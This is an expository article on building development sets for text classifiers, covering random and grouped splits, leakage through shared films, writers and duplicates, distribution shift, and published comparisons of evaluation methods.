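# Development sets for robust text classifiers: random splits and shifted test data

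## What a development set is for, and the case of film reviews

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. Examples include spam filters and programs that try to tell machine-written essays from human ones or to catch prompts written to make a chatbot misbehave. A sentiment classifier labels a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. Nearly all text classifiers now learn from examples. A developer collects texts with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those labels.

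A good match on those same texts proves little, because a large enough model can achieve it by storing them. Developers therefore divide their labelled texts into three parts. They train the model on the *training set* and keep the other two out of training. They use the *development set*, also called the validation set, to tune the model, compare it with alternatives and check it before the test. They use the *test set* once, after making all their choices, to estimate how well the finished model performs.

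The test set has to be separate because a score used to choose a model tends to be too high. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the development set. Part of its lead is probably luck, because the development set happened to leave out texts it would have got wrong. Its accuracy therefore tends to drop on new texts.

### Three jobs

The first use of a development set is *model selection*, which means choosing among models, settings, prompts or checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) by their development score. Omernick and Chollet (2019), in *Text classification from scratch*, a tutorial for the Keras programming library, give this as the reason for having a validation set and warn against using the test set for it. In the tutorial's printed run, which makes three passes through the training data,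 the best checkpoint is the last one by development accuracy but the first one by development loss, a penalty that is heaviest when the model is confident and wrong. Accuracy rises from 85.9% to 86.6% to 87.6%, while loss also rises, from 0.331 to 0.350 to 0.379.

Second, developers use the set to choose a decision threshold. Most classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, and the threshold is how high that number must be for the text to count as positive. A sentiment tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses 0.5, which is sensible when the two classes are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious. The errors are not equally serious for a filter that blocks malicious prompts. Its developer may want to block no more than one harmless prompt in a hundred, and can use the scores of the harmless prompts in the development set to find a threshold that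 does this.

The third use of a development set is to forecast how well a model will perform in use. A developer who sees 86% on the development set expects about 86% in practice, and may use that estimate to decide whether to release the model.

A flawed development set can be unsuitable for one of these uses and still good enough for another. If it overstates the accuracy of every candidate by five points, the best model still ranks first, but the forecast is five points too high. If it overstates the accuracy of some candidates more than others, it can also lead to the wrong choice of model. A threshold depends on where the scores of each class lie, so it can be badly placed even when the estimate of overall accuracy is about right.

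### The assumption behind a random split

Most developers get their development set from a *random split*, in which each example goes to training, development or test data by chance, whatever film, author or source it comes from. There is a good mathematical argument for doing this. Write P for the distribution that produces pairs of a text x and its label y. Assume that every labelled example is an independent draw from P, and that the texts the model will meet later are independent draws from the same P. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Now take a model f that has learned from the training part alone and compute its accuracy on m development examples:

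accuracy = (1/m) · Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ]

The term 1[…] is 1 when the model's label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Under the assumption, the development score is an average over m independent trials, each of which succeeds with probability a, the model's accuracy on future texts. If the developer fixed the model beforehand, the score equals a on average, with a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/m). For 5,000 reviews and an accuracy of 86%, the standard error is about half a percentage point.

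The argument holds for any kind of model, even one that memorises, because memorising will help as much on later draws from P as it does on the development set. But it assumes that examples are drawn independently and from the same distribution, and both parts of that assumption are doubtful for film reviews. Two reviews of the same film share character names and plot, and often a verdict, so they are not independent in the way that reviews of different films are. Next year's reviews will also discuss films that do not exist yet. Such a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces the data a model is later used on is called a *distribution shift*.

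### Film reviews before and after 2011

In an early study of film reviews, *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan collected reviews from a newsgroup archive on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). They accepted fewer than 20 reviews per author in each sentiment category so that a few prolific reviewers would not dominate. This left 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews by 144 people. They did not cap the number of reviews per film, and one film had 27.

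A later version of the collection became a standard benchmark. In *A Sentimental Education*, Pang and Lee (2004) describe 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, again with a cap per author, and score classifiers on them by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the reviews into ten folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat this for every fold and average the results. The cap limits each author's weight in the collection, but the same author or film can still appear in both the training and test data. Pang and Lee did avoid shared films when they trained a second classifier to separate opinion from plot summary. They trained it only on sentences about films released after 2001, so that it would not overlap with the reviews, which all date from before 2002. The folds of reviews, however, mixed films at random.

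In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011), Maas, Daly and colleagues measured the effect of that mixing. They extracted the film title for each of the 2,000 reviews and found that 1,299 shared a film with at least one other review. These reviews covered 406 films, and for 249 of them (61%) every review had the same label. If labels were unrelated to the film, two reviews of the same film would agree only about half the time and larger groups less often, and the 406 films averaged more than three reviews each. In the published folds, roughly half of the reviews in each test fold had a review of the same film, with the same label, in the training data. A model could do well on such reviews by associating a character's name with a label.

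That count shows that a classifier could score well by memorising films, but not how much any classifier gained from doing so. Maas and colleagues report no run on the old collection with different films in the training and test sets, and comparing their scores on the old and new collections is no substitute. A classifier that looks only at which words a review contains reached 85.45% on Pang and Lee's reviews and 87.80% on the new dataset, where memorising films should not help. The higher score on the stricter test presumably comes from having 25,000 training reviews instead of 1,800.

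The new dataset, usually called IMDB, has 25,000 labelled training reviews and 25,000 labelled test reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each half. Reviews rated 4 or less out of 10 stars count as negative and those rated 7 or more as positive, and the labelled halves contain no reviews rated in between. Another 50,000 reviews are unlabelled, for methods that can learn from raw text. The collection includes at most 30 reviews of any film because, as Maas and colleagues explain in the README, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings. No film appears in both labelled halves, so memorising film-specific words should not significantly help a model on the test set.

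Later work calls the reviews of one film a *group*, a set of examples that share something a model could memorise, such as a film, an author or an annotator. A *grouped split* puts all examples of a group on the same side. IMDB's two halves are a grouped split by film only. The README mentions no separation of reviewers, so one person's reviews may well appear in both halves, and every review comes from the same website. The labelled reviews also differ from a live feed, which would include ratings of five and six and would rarely be exactly half negative.

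(Maas and colleagues did not give up the i.i.d. assumption altogether. The objective with which they train their own model treats documents as i.i.d. samples. It is a convenient simplification for fitting a model, and they declined to rely on it for the test.)

### The missing development set

IMDB has no official development set. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists only training, test and unlabelled parts. Maas and colleagues chose their classifier's settings by cross-validation inside the training half, but did not state whether they kept all reviews of a film in the same fold. Later users have had to devise their own development sets.

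Standard tutorials create a development set with a random split. The TensorFlow tutorial notes that the dataset "lacks a validation set" and has the reader split the training half 80:20, giving 20,000 reviews for training and 5,000 for development. Omernick and Chollet make the same split. They also caution the reader to fix the random seed, the number that makes a shuffle repeatable, or turn shuffling off, so that the two parts do not overlap. This keeps the same review from landing in both parts, but hundreds of films can still have reviews in both.

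The development reviews therefore share films with the training data, unlike the test reviews. The grouped split keeps shared films from inflating the final test score, but not the development scores used for earlier decisions, such as when to stop training. The TensorFlow tutorial recommends stopping once development accuracy no longer increases. If a model is learning film-specific words, its development accuracy can keep rising, so training continues with no benefit for reviews of other films.

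Both tutorials report a higher score on the development set than on the test set: 86.1% against 85.5% for TensorFlow, and 87.6% against 86.4% for Omernick and Chollet. These are single runs, so the gaps are weak evidence that the shared films raise the development score. By the formula above, the chance error of each gap is about half a point. The first gap is therefore close to what luck alone would produce, and the second is a little over twice the chance error. The formula also understates that error, because it treats reviews of one film as independent.

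Some tutorials do without a development set. In Hugging Face's guide *Text classification*, the reader trains DistilBERT, a small language model, on the training half for two passes. The program measures the model on the test half after each pass and keeps the better checkpoint. Another Hugging Face tutorial uses the "test" split for validation. The model is at least measured on films it has not seen, which a random split does not ensure. But the test half has become the development set, so no untouched data remains for a final estimate. The harm is surely slight with only two checkpoints to choose from, but it would grow if a developer used the same recipe to compare a hundred settings.

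### Known films, new films and new sources

How much the shared films matter depends on what the developer wants to know. A streaming service with a fixed catalogue, for example, might want to know whether the model will work on new reviews of films that are already covered in the training data. If most reviewers so far hated a film, the next review that mentions its hero is probably hostile too, so the hero's name is fair evidence for the classifier to use. Because future reviews cover the same films as the training reviews, the i.i.d. assumption is roughly true, and a random split gives a reasonable forecast of how well the model will do.

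The other question is whether the model will work on new films or new sources. A service that labels reviews of next month's releases needs to know this, and the names of heroes in old films will not help it. For that service, such a name is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data to come. The random split also suffers from *leakage*, which means that training gives the model information about the evaluation examples that it would not have in real use (here, how reviewers received those particular films). Both terms depend on the intended use as well as the data, since the same name in the same reviews is sound evidence for the streaming service.

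Reviews from a new source differ more from the training data than reviews of new films from the same source. A *source* is the website, dataset or collection procedure that examples come from, and many papers call it a "domain". A classifier that works well on reviews of unfamiliar films on IMDb may still do badly on newspaper reviews, which differ in length and tone and seldom include a score out of ten.

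| Evaluation data, for a model trained on part of IMDB's training half | Films shared with the training data? | Website shared? | What its accuracy estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the training half | Yes | Yes | Performance on new reviews of known films |
| The test half | No | Yes | Performance on new films, same website |
| Reviews from another website | Perhaps | No | Performance on that new source |

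A developer with labelled data from several sources can directly test how well a model handles new sources. In *leave-one-source-out* evaluation, the developer trains on all sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every source. The average accuracy can hide a source on which the model fails, so many researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group or source where the model does worst.

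A developer who cares about new films or new sources needs to find the model's failures on them before the test, while there is still time to change the model. This requires a *shifted development set*, one whose films, authors, sources or period differ from those of the training data. The IMDB download already includes the data needed to build one, since its README describes files that link every review to its film's page.

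## Why a random split gives too high a score

A random split overstates performance on new films or new sources when development texts resemble the training texts in ways that future texts will not. A development text can share a film, a writer or a source with a training text, or be nearly a copy of one. The model gets some development examples right because of these similarities.

### Shared films

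Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to 10,662 sentences from film reviews. The classifier multiplies the count of each word by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the sentence is positive. Training raises a word's coefficient if it occurs mostly in positive sentences and lowers it if it occurs mostly in negative ones. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive coefficients, but so did "Spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews. "Seagal", the surname of an actor known mainly for martial-arts films, got a more negative coefficient than "failure".

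To separate such names from words that express an opinion, Wang and Culotta looked for pairs of sentences that use different words in similar contexts. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" begins a positive sentence, while "it's rare to see a movie that" begins a negative one, so "refreshing" seems to matter. But sentences containing "smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" and "works under the direction of Kevin" have the same label, which suggests that "Spielberg" doesn't matter. More complex models also treat the name as positive. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that a fine-tuned language model represents "Spielberg" much like genuinely positive words.

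A random split hides this mistake because the name predicts the label equally well in both parts of the data. Wang and Culotta do not expect accuracy on a random sample to rise if the model stops using such names. The mistake shows up when Spielberg makes a bad film and the classifier labels negative reviews of it as positive.

A director's name at least has some bearing on the director's next film. The name of a minor character usually belongs to one film, and it helps the model only if other reviews of that film are in the training data. In a random split they nearly always are. Take a film with k reviews, and send each review to the development set with probability p, independently of the others. Now pick one of its reviews that landed in the development set. The film is absent from the training data only if the other k − 1 reviews landed in the development set too, which happens with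 probability p^(k−1). The probability that the film also occurs in training is therefore

1 − p^(k−1)

| Reviews of the film (k) | 10% held out | 20% held out | 50% held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 96% | 75% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 93.8% |

A smaller development set makes the overlap worse, since it leaves more reviews in training. (Most real splits fix the size of the development set, so the assignments are not quite independent, but with thousands of reviews the difference is negligible.)

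The formula agrees with the counts by Maas and colleagues for the older collection, in which 1,299 of the 2,000 reviews share a film with at least one other review. If 10% of the reviews are held out at a time, at least 90% of those 1,299 should have a companion, meaning another review of the same film, in the training folds. That is between 58% and 65% of all the reviews. Maas and colleagues found that about 50% had a companion with the same label, which is plausible if some reviewers of the same film disagreed.

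For a whole dataset, let r be the share of development reviews whose film also occurs in training. It is the average of 1 − p^(k−1) over reviews, so films with many reviews count for more. Development accuracy is then a weighted mean of the model's accuracy on seen films and on new ones:

development accuracy = r · a_seen + (1 − r) · a_new

Subtracting a_new gives the amount by which the development score overstates accuracy on new films, r · (a_seen − a_new).

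Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the reviews are the only review of their film, 20% belong to films with two reviews and 70% to films with five. With 20% of the reviews held out, r = 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.998, or about 0.86. Model A has learned many film-specific words and correctly classifies 90% of reviews of seen films but only 84% of reviews of new ones. Its development accuracy is 0.86 × 90% + 0.14 × 84% = 89.2%, about five points higher than its accuracy on new films. Model B does not use film-specific words and scores 86% on both kinds. Model A therefore scores about three points higher than B on the development set but two points lower on new films.

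A high r does not by itself mean a large error. If a model does not use film-specific words, a_seen and a_new may be equal, in which case the overlap does not raise the score. Scoring the model separately on the few development reviews whose film is absent from training is not a reliable way to check this. Most of these will be the only review of their film, and such films are probably more obscure than the rest, so any difference in accuracy could have another cause.

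### Shared authors and annotators

A reviewer might end every review with "Until next time, popcorn fans" and dislike nearly everything. A model trained on a dozen of his reviews could label the thirteenth from its last line. Keeping all reviews of a film on the same side of the split would not prevent this, because he writes about many films.

The same can happen when paid workers write the texts for a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three such datasets with BERT, a widely used language model. In OpenBookQA, 84 workers wrote 5,457 multiple-choice questions about science. In CommonsenseQA, 132 workers wrote 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge. In MNLI, 380 workers produced 402,517 pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In all three, a few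 workers wrote much of the data.

Geva and colleagues first added the identity of each example's writer to the model's input. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, though the rise on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). Knowing who wrote an example thus helps predict its label in at least two of the datasets. They then trained BERT to recognise the five most productive workers from the text alone. The F1 score, which falls with both missed and false identifications and is 1 when there are none, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA workers and 0.8 for one person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA. On MNLI it stayed below 0.5.

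These two results show that a model could benefit from recognising the writer, but not that an ordinary model does. To test this, Geva and colleagues compared random splits with splits of the same size in which the development examples came from workers absent from training. On OpenBookQA, they held out five small groups of workers in turn, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each group than on a random split. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half the groups. The CommonsenseQA results also varied so much between repeated runs that little can be concluded from most of the differences.

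Geva and colleagues tested whether accuracy is lower on unseen workers only because those workers write harder questions. They held out one productive worker at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's examples into the training data, removing as many others to keep its size constant. If the examples are hard in themselves, this should change little. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA but barely changed on MNLI. On the first two datasets, the model had therefore been missing something specific to the worker. This was probably habits of phrasing, but a worker's questions may also share subject matter, and the experiment does not separate the two. On MNLI, workers seem to differ mostly in how difficult their examples are. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and more even spread of work across people make models less sensitive to any one writer,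 but they still recommend that the workers behind a test set should not appear in the training set.

### Near-duplicate texts

A viewer posts the review "Worst film of the year. Avoid." and a day later posts it again with two exclamation marks. If a random split puts one copy in a development set holding 20% of the data, the other is in the training set with probability 80%, by the formula above with k = 2. The model can then give the development copy the label it memorized from the training copy.

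Some datasets contain near-copies because of how they are built. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) examined a dataset of sentences from biomedical documents, where the task is to decide whether two proteins interact. A sentence that names three proteins becomes several examples with almost the same words, one for each pair. For every test example, they compared word counts to find the most similar training example, scoring similarity from 0 to 100. The average similarity was 97 when they split the examples at random and 67 when they kept all examples from a document on the same side of the split. Three models scored 13 to 14 F1 points lower on the second split.

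High similarity between training and test examples does not always raise the score. Elangovan and colleagues also looked at SST2, a set of short passages from film reviews, and found "good movie" in the training data and "it's still not a good movie" in the test data. The two get a similarity of 100 because the comparison leaves out common words such as "not". A model that copied the label of the first would presumably get the second wrong. Accuracy was 92.8% on the quarter of SST2 test examples least similar to the training data and 92.9% on the most similar quarter.

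Examples that are unique as a whole can also share parts. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (Sharma, Graesser and colleagues, 2019) uses 404,290 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same. Every pair is unique, but 111,780 of the 537,933 questions occur in more than one pair, and one occurs 158 times. If the training data mark A as a duplicate of B and B as a duplicate of C, the label for the pair A and C follows without any understanding of the questions.

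Sharma and colleagues made one split that allowed the same question to appear in both the training and development sets, and another that did not. A linear classifier scored 78.8% on the first development set and 65.9% on the second. Always answering "not a duplicate" would score about 63%. They still preferred the first split because people on Quora tend to repeat questions. That is a sound reason if the classifier will mostly be used on familiar questions, just as a random split suits a service with a fixed catalogue of films. But the score on the first split is a poor guide to how the classifier would do when a new subject leads to many new questions.

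### Sources that give away the label

Developers often collect the two classes from different sources. This is almost unavoidable for a detector of malicious prompts, because attacks come from dedicated collections, while sources of harmless text such as office email archives contain hardly any. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. The harmless ones include Enron emails. The malicious ones include WildJailbreak, where a typical prompt wraps a harmful request in a story, for example about two bots, one of which wants to know how to make a toxin.

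A model can do well on such data by learning that emails are harmless and role-play is malicious. In use, it would miss an attack hidden in an email, and it might block a novelist who wants help with dialogue. Recognising the source is enough for a high score. Suppose half of the examples come from sources where every example has the same label, and the other half from sources where 60% do. A model that identifies each example's source and predicts that source's most common label is right on 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% of a random development set, without having learned anything about attacks.

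The sources in Fomin's collection are easy to recognise. He trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, based on a language model's internal activations on the prompt, and it was right 96.6% of the time. The detectors also appear to use information about the source, since they score worse on a dataset left out of training entirely than in ordinary cross-validation.

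When Fomin restricted the comparison to datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, a gap of 12.5 points remained, so single-class datasets are only part of the problem. One explanation is what he calls a context-dependent shortcut. A feature may occur in both harmful and harmless prompts across many datasets, and be associated with harm only because of the particular mixture of datasets in training. Requests for computer code could be such a feature if the mixture contained more malicious coding prompts than ordinary ones. Adding or removing one dataset can weaken or reverse the association.

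*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes a similar problem in detectors of machine-written text. The detectors come close to the best published scores on two benchmarks but fail on text from other domains or generators. The paper attributes this to the detectors relying on the style of a particular dataset instead of stable signs of machine authorship.

### What a grouped split leaves in place

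A grouped split removes the leakage that comes from the groups it keeps together. When the groups are films, the developer in effect assumes that films, rather than individual reviews, are independent draws from one distribution. If future films are like those in the data, accuracy on the held-out films is a fair forecast of accuracy on future ones.

But the held-out films come from the same website and years as the rest of the data, and next year's films may differ from them. Such a difference is called distribution shift, and it would remain even if the developer removed every form of leakage. We write S for the distribution that produced the training data and T for the one that produces the texts in use. As before, x is a text and y is its label.

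*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of texts, S(x) ≠ T(x), with no change in the distribution of labels for a given text, S(y | x) = T(y | x). For example, a classifier trained on long, considered reviews might have to label one-line comments typed on a phone. "Dull from start to finish" is negative in both settings, but texts that short are far more common among the comments, and the classifier's training data contained few of them.

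Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change but the texts within each class do not. In the notation above, which follows *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), S(y) ≠ T(y) while S(x | y) = T(x | y). For example, IMDB is half negative, while a live feed might be only 20% negative. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones (again invented numbers). Its accuracy rises from 85% on the balanced data to 88% on the feed, but the share of reviews marked negative that really are negative falls from 89% to 67%, because a larger proportion of the feed is positive reviews that the classifier can wrongly mark as negative.

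In the third case the relation between text and label changes, so that S(y | x) ≠ T(y | x). For example, "I was asleep within ten minutes" is negative in a film review but positive in a pillow review. In a milder version, users of one website give seven stars to films they call "fine, I suppose", while users of another give four stars to films they describe the same way.

Real shifts usually mix these cases, and it can be hard to tell them apart. Breitholtz and Johansson note that no statistical test can confirm covariate shift. With only unlabelled texts, a developer can see that the texts have changed but not whether their labels have. The type of shift can also depend on which features the model uses. A hostile review of a bad Spielberg film is as clearly negative as any other, so for a careful reader only the texts have changed. But if a model relies on the director's name, the relation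 between that name and the label has changed too.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do after such a shift. A domain, in their sense, is a distribution over texts together with a rule that labels them. For a classifier h trained on domain S and used on domain T,

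ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The terms ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the two domains. The other two terms depend on H, the set of classifiers that the training procedure could produce, such as all classifiers that add up weighted word counts.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two domains are for the classifiers in H. For each pair of these classifiers, it compares how often the two disagree on texts from S with how often they disagree on texts from T. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. Its definition doesn't use labels.

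The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in H works well on both, so we cannot expect training on S alone to produce a good classifier for T. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small for sentiment, because a classifier that gives weight to words of praise and blame should work for most products.

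To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on T exceeds their rate on S by at most ½ d(S, T). On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

A development set drawn at random from the training data estimates ε_S(h), the first term on the right. It contains no information about the other two terms, so a classifier with a perfect development score can still have a high error rate on T.

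The bound seldom predicts how high that error will be, partly because the divergence is a worst case over all pairs of classifiers. Suppose every review on a new website ends with the line "Posted from our app", which never occurs in the training data. A classifier that looks only for this line and one that gives every text the same label disagree on every text from T and on none from S. The divergence is then 2, which makes the bound at least 100% and therefore uninformative, even though the added line would not reduce the accuracy of a sentiment classifier that ignores it.

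The quantities are also hard to obtain. Estimating λ requires labelled texts from T, and as Ben-David and colleagues remark, a developer with enough of those would not need to rely on a classifier trained elsewhere. The divergence has to come from a finite sample, which adds another term to the bound:

4 · √((2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled texts from each domain, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. In their experiments on Amazon product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers with v = 1,601 and at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With δ = 0.05, the extra term alone is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical results. The problem is worse for neural networks,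 because their VC dimension grows with the number of parameters.

Later bounds have only partly improved on this. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 of them and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. They computed four on two image-classification tasks, under deliberately favourable assumptions, and all four allowed an error above 100%. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose the starting point of the analysis. However, the assumptions included covariate shift and *overlap* (every input possible in T is also possible in S), and a developer facing an unfamiliar website can rarely assume either.

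The theory is more useful for comparing domains. Ben-David and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell unlabelled reviews of one product type from those of another, and used its success as a rough measure of the distance between them. When they trained a sentiment classifier on one type and tested it on the other, larger distances went with larger losses. With clothing reviews as the target, the distance for books and for DVDs was well above one half, so it could not be used to estimate the error itself. A developer can use such a distance to guess which new source will raise the error most, but needs labelled texts from that source to measure the increase.

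## How large the overstatement has been

Researchers measure how much a random split overstates performance by comparing two scores for the same kind of model, one on a random slice of the original data and one on labelled text from elsewhere. Published comparisons have found differences from about one point to more than thirty. Besides leakage and shortcuts, these differences can also reflect harder text or annotators who applied the labels differently. Developers can ignore the distinction between these causes if they only want a forecast, but not if they want to close the gap, because no change to the split or the model will make ambiguous text clear.

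### Seven tasks and five kinds of evaluation data

*We Need To Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared five kinds of evaluation data on seven language tasks. The tasks include news classification, where a model sorts headlines into five genres, and part-of-speech tagging, where it marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Two others are *probes*, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal representation of a sentence as input to test what information it contains. One probe must detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, and the other must identify a word in the sentence.

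Five of the tasks came with a *standard split*, a fixed division shared by everyone who uses the dataset. Søgaard and colleagues also split the data randomly several times and averaged the results. They then made two deliberately biased splits. One put the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, into the test set. The other, an *adversarial split*, made the test examples as different as possible from the training examples. They also tested on *new samples*, text from a similar source that any user would expect the model to handle, such as headlines from a later year.

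Because a score of 80% means more on a task with many classes than on one with two, they report most results as error reduction:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the model's score and p_b is the score of random guessing. The result is the share of a guesser's errors that the model avoids. It is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than guessing, and negative for one that does worse.

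| Task | Standard split | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News classification | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Swapped words (probe) | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Word in sentence (probe) | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Emoji prediction | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
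| Headline writing | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (lower is better) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

For headline writing, the baseline copies the article's first sentence instead of guessing. The translation quality figures are the model's typical error in predicting how much editing a machine translation needs.

The random splits overstated performance on all seven tasks. In news classification the difference was modest, with a score of 0.681 on the random split and 0.618 on the new samples. If the five genres were equally common, those scores would mean accuracies of about 74% and 69%. The swapped-word probe's score fell from 0.808 to 0.450. If half of the sentences contained a swap, the probe would be wrong on 9.6% of a random test set and 27.5% of the new samples.

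Testing on the longest texts did not always reduce the overstatement. On news and emoji, the models did better on these texts than on a random sample, presumably because a long headline gives more clues to its subject. The adversarial splits came closest to the new samples on average, but were still too favourable on four tasks and too harsh on the other three. Søgaard and colleagues measured closeness by the mean squared difference from the new-sample score, which was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for the longest sentences and 0.011 for adversarial splits. This average mixes different units, and more than half of the random-split figure comes from the swapped-word probe alone, but leaving that probe out does not change the order of the three.

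Some of the new samples differed more from the training data than others. The tagger was trained on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on new ones from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. To check that the two sources were similar, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell them apart by their common words. It was right 69% of the time, only slightly more than the 64% it achieved on two sections of the *Journal*. But they acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain the tagger's lower score. The probes were trained on sentences from the Toronto Book Corpus and tested on new ones from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Older prose often orders its words differently, so part of the large drop on swapped words may reflect a difference between sources too large for most users to call them similar.

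The passage of time can also lower scores. Søgaard and colleagues trained the headline model on news articles from 1994–1998, on articles from 1999–2003, and on a random half of both periods, with similar amounts of text each time. They tested all three versions on articles from 2004 with ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a generated headline shares with the real one. The model scored 0.208 when trained on the recent articles and 0.205 when trained on the random half, but only 0.161 when trained on the older articles. Copying the first sentence scores 0.110, so training on older articles removed about half of the model's lead over that method. One cause was that headlines gradually moved from "U.S." to "US", and the model trained on older articles wrote "US" less often.

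### The case for random splits

Søgaard and colleagues were responding to *We need to talk about standard splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019), which had recommended random splits for a different reason. For almost two decades, researchers had compared part-of-speech taggers on one standard split of *Wall Street Journal* text, and they had rarely published results that did not beat the record. A tagger could get the best score because it happened to suit that test set.

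Gorman and Bedrick selected nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018 that had each claimed the best result on the standard split, and got six of them to run. They trained and tested these six on the standard split and on 20 random splits, checking each difference for statistical significance. Most of the ranking stayed the same. But the Stanford tagger's lead over the LAPOS tagger did not. Stanford scored 97.35% to LAPOS's 97.22% on the standard split, but it was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits and scored lower on two. On a re-annotated version of the text, it was never significantly better and scored lower on 14 splits.

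Repeated random splits can thus show whether one system would still beat another on a different sample from the same collection. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know whether the lead would also hold on text from outside the collection, and in one comparison, between two versions of their own tagger, it did not. The tagger ends with a conditional random field, a component that chooses the tags of a sentence together instead of one at a time. Adding this component raised the tagger's score from 0.952 to 0.962 on random splits but lowered it from 0.930 to 0.927 on the Xinhua articles. A developer who relied on random splits would have chosen the version that does slightly worse on new text. Søgaard and colleagues report that the reversal is statistically significant, but a single pair of taggers cannot show how often such reversals happen.

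Gorman and Bedrick noticed that scores were slightly higher on the random splits and suspected that shuffling individual sentences was the cause. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training document and only once in the test set. Shuffling the sentences spreads such a word across the training and test sets. Splitting by document would prevent this.

### When random splits gave better models

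Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, compared random and adversarial splits on another task, dividing words into meaningful parts (such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s"). They favoured random splits. They tested four kinds of model on data from 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. For each language, they set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as a new sample and divided the remaining words 90:10 into training and evaluation data, either at random or adversarially.

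They also chose some of the new samples at random and others to be as different as possible from the remaining words. The table gives the average F1 scores of the strongest model, a conditional random field.

| New sample | Split of the remaining words | Score on evaluation data | Score on new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| As different as possible | Random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
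| As different as possible | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The random split accurately forecast the score on new words when they were drawn at random from the same list, as expected under the i.i.d. assumption. When the new words were unusual, the random split overstated the score by 15 points and the adversarial split overstated it by 8. Yet the model trained on the random split did better on those words, scoring 0.65 against 0.59 for the one trained on the adversarial split, and the other three models also did better when trained on the random split. In a regression that controlled for the kind of model and the make-up of the data, random splits were associated with significantly higher scores in 16 of the 19 languages.

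The likely reason is that an adversarial split puts the most unusual words into the evaluation data, where the model cannot learn from them, while a random split leaves most of them in training. The random split therefore produced the better model, and the adversarial split gave the better forecast of its performance. A developer can get much of both benefits by choosing a configuration on a shifted development set and then retraining with it on all the data, although the development score will come from a model trained on less data than the final one.

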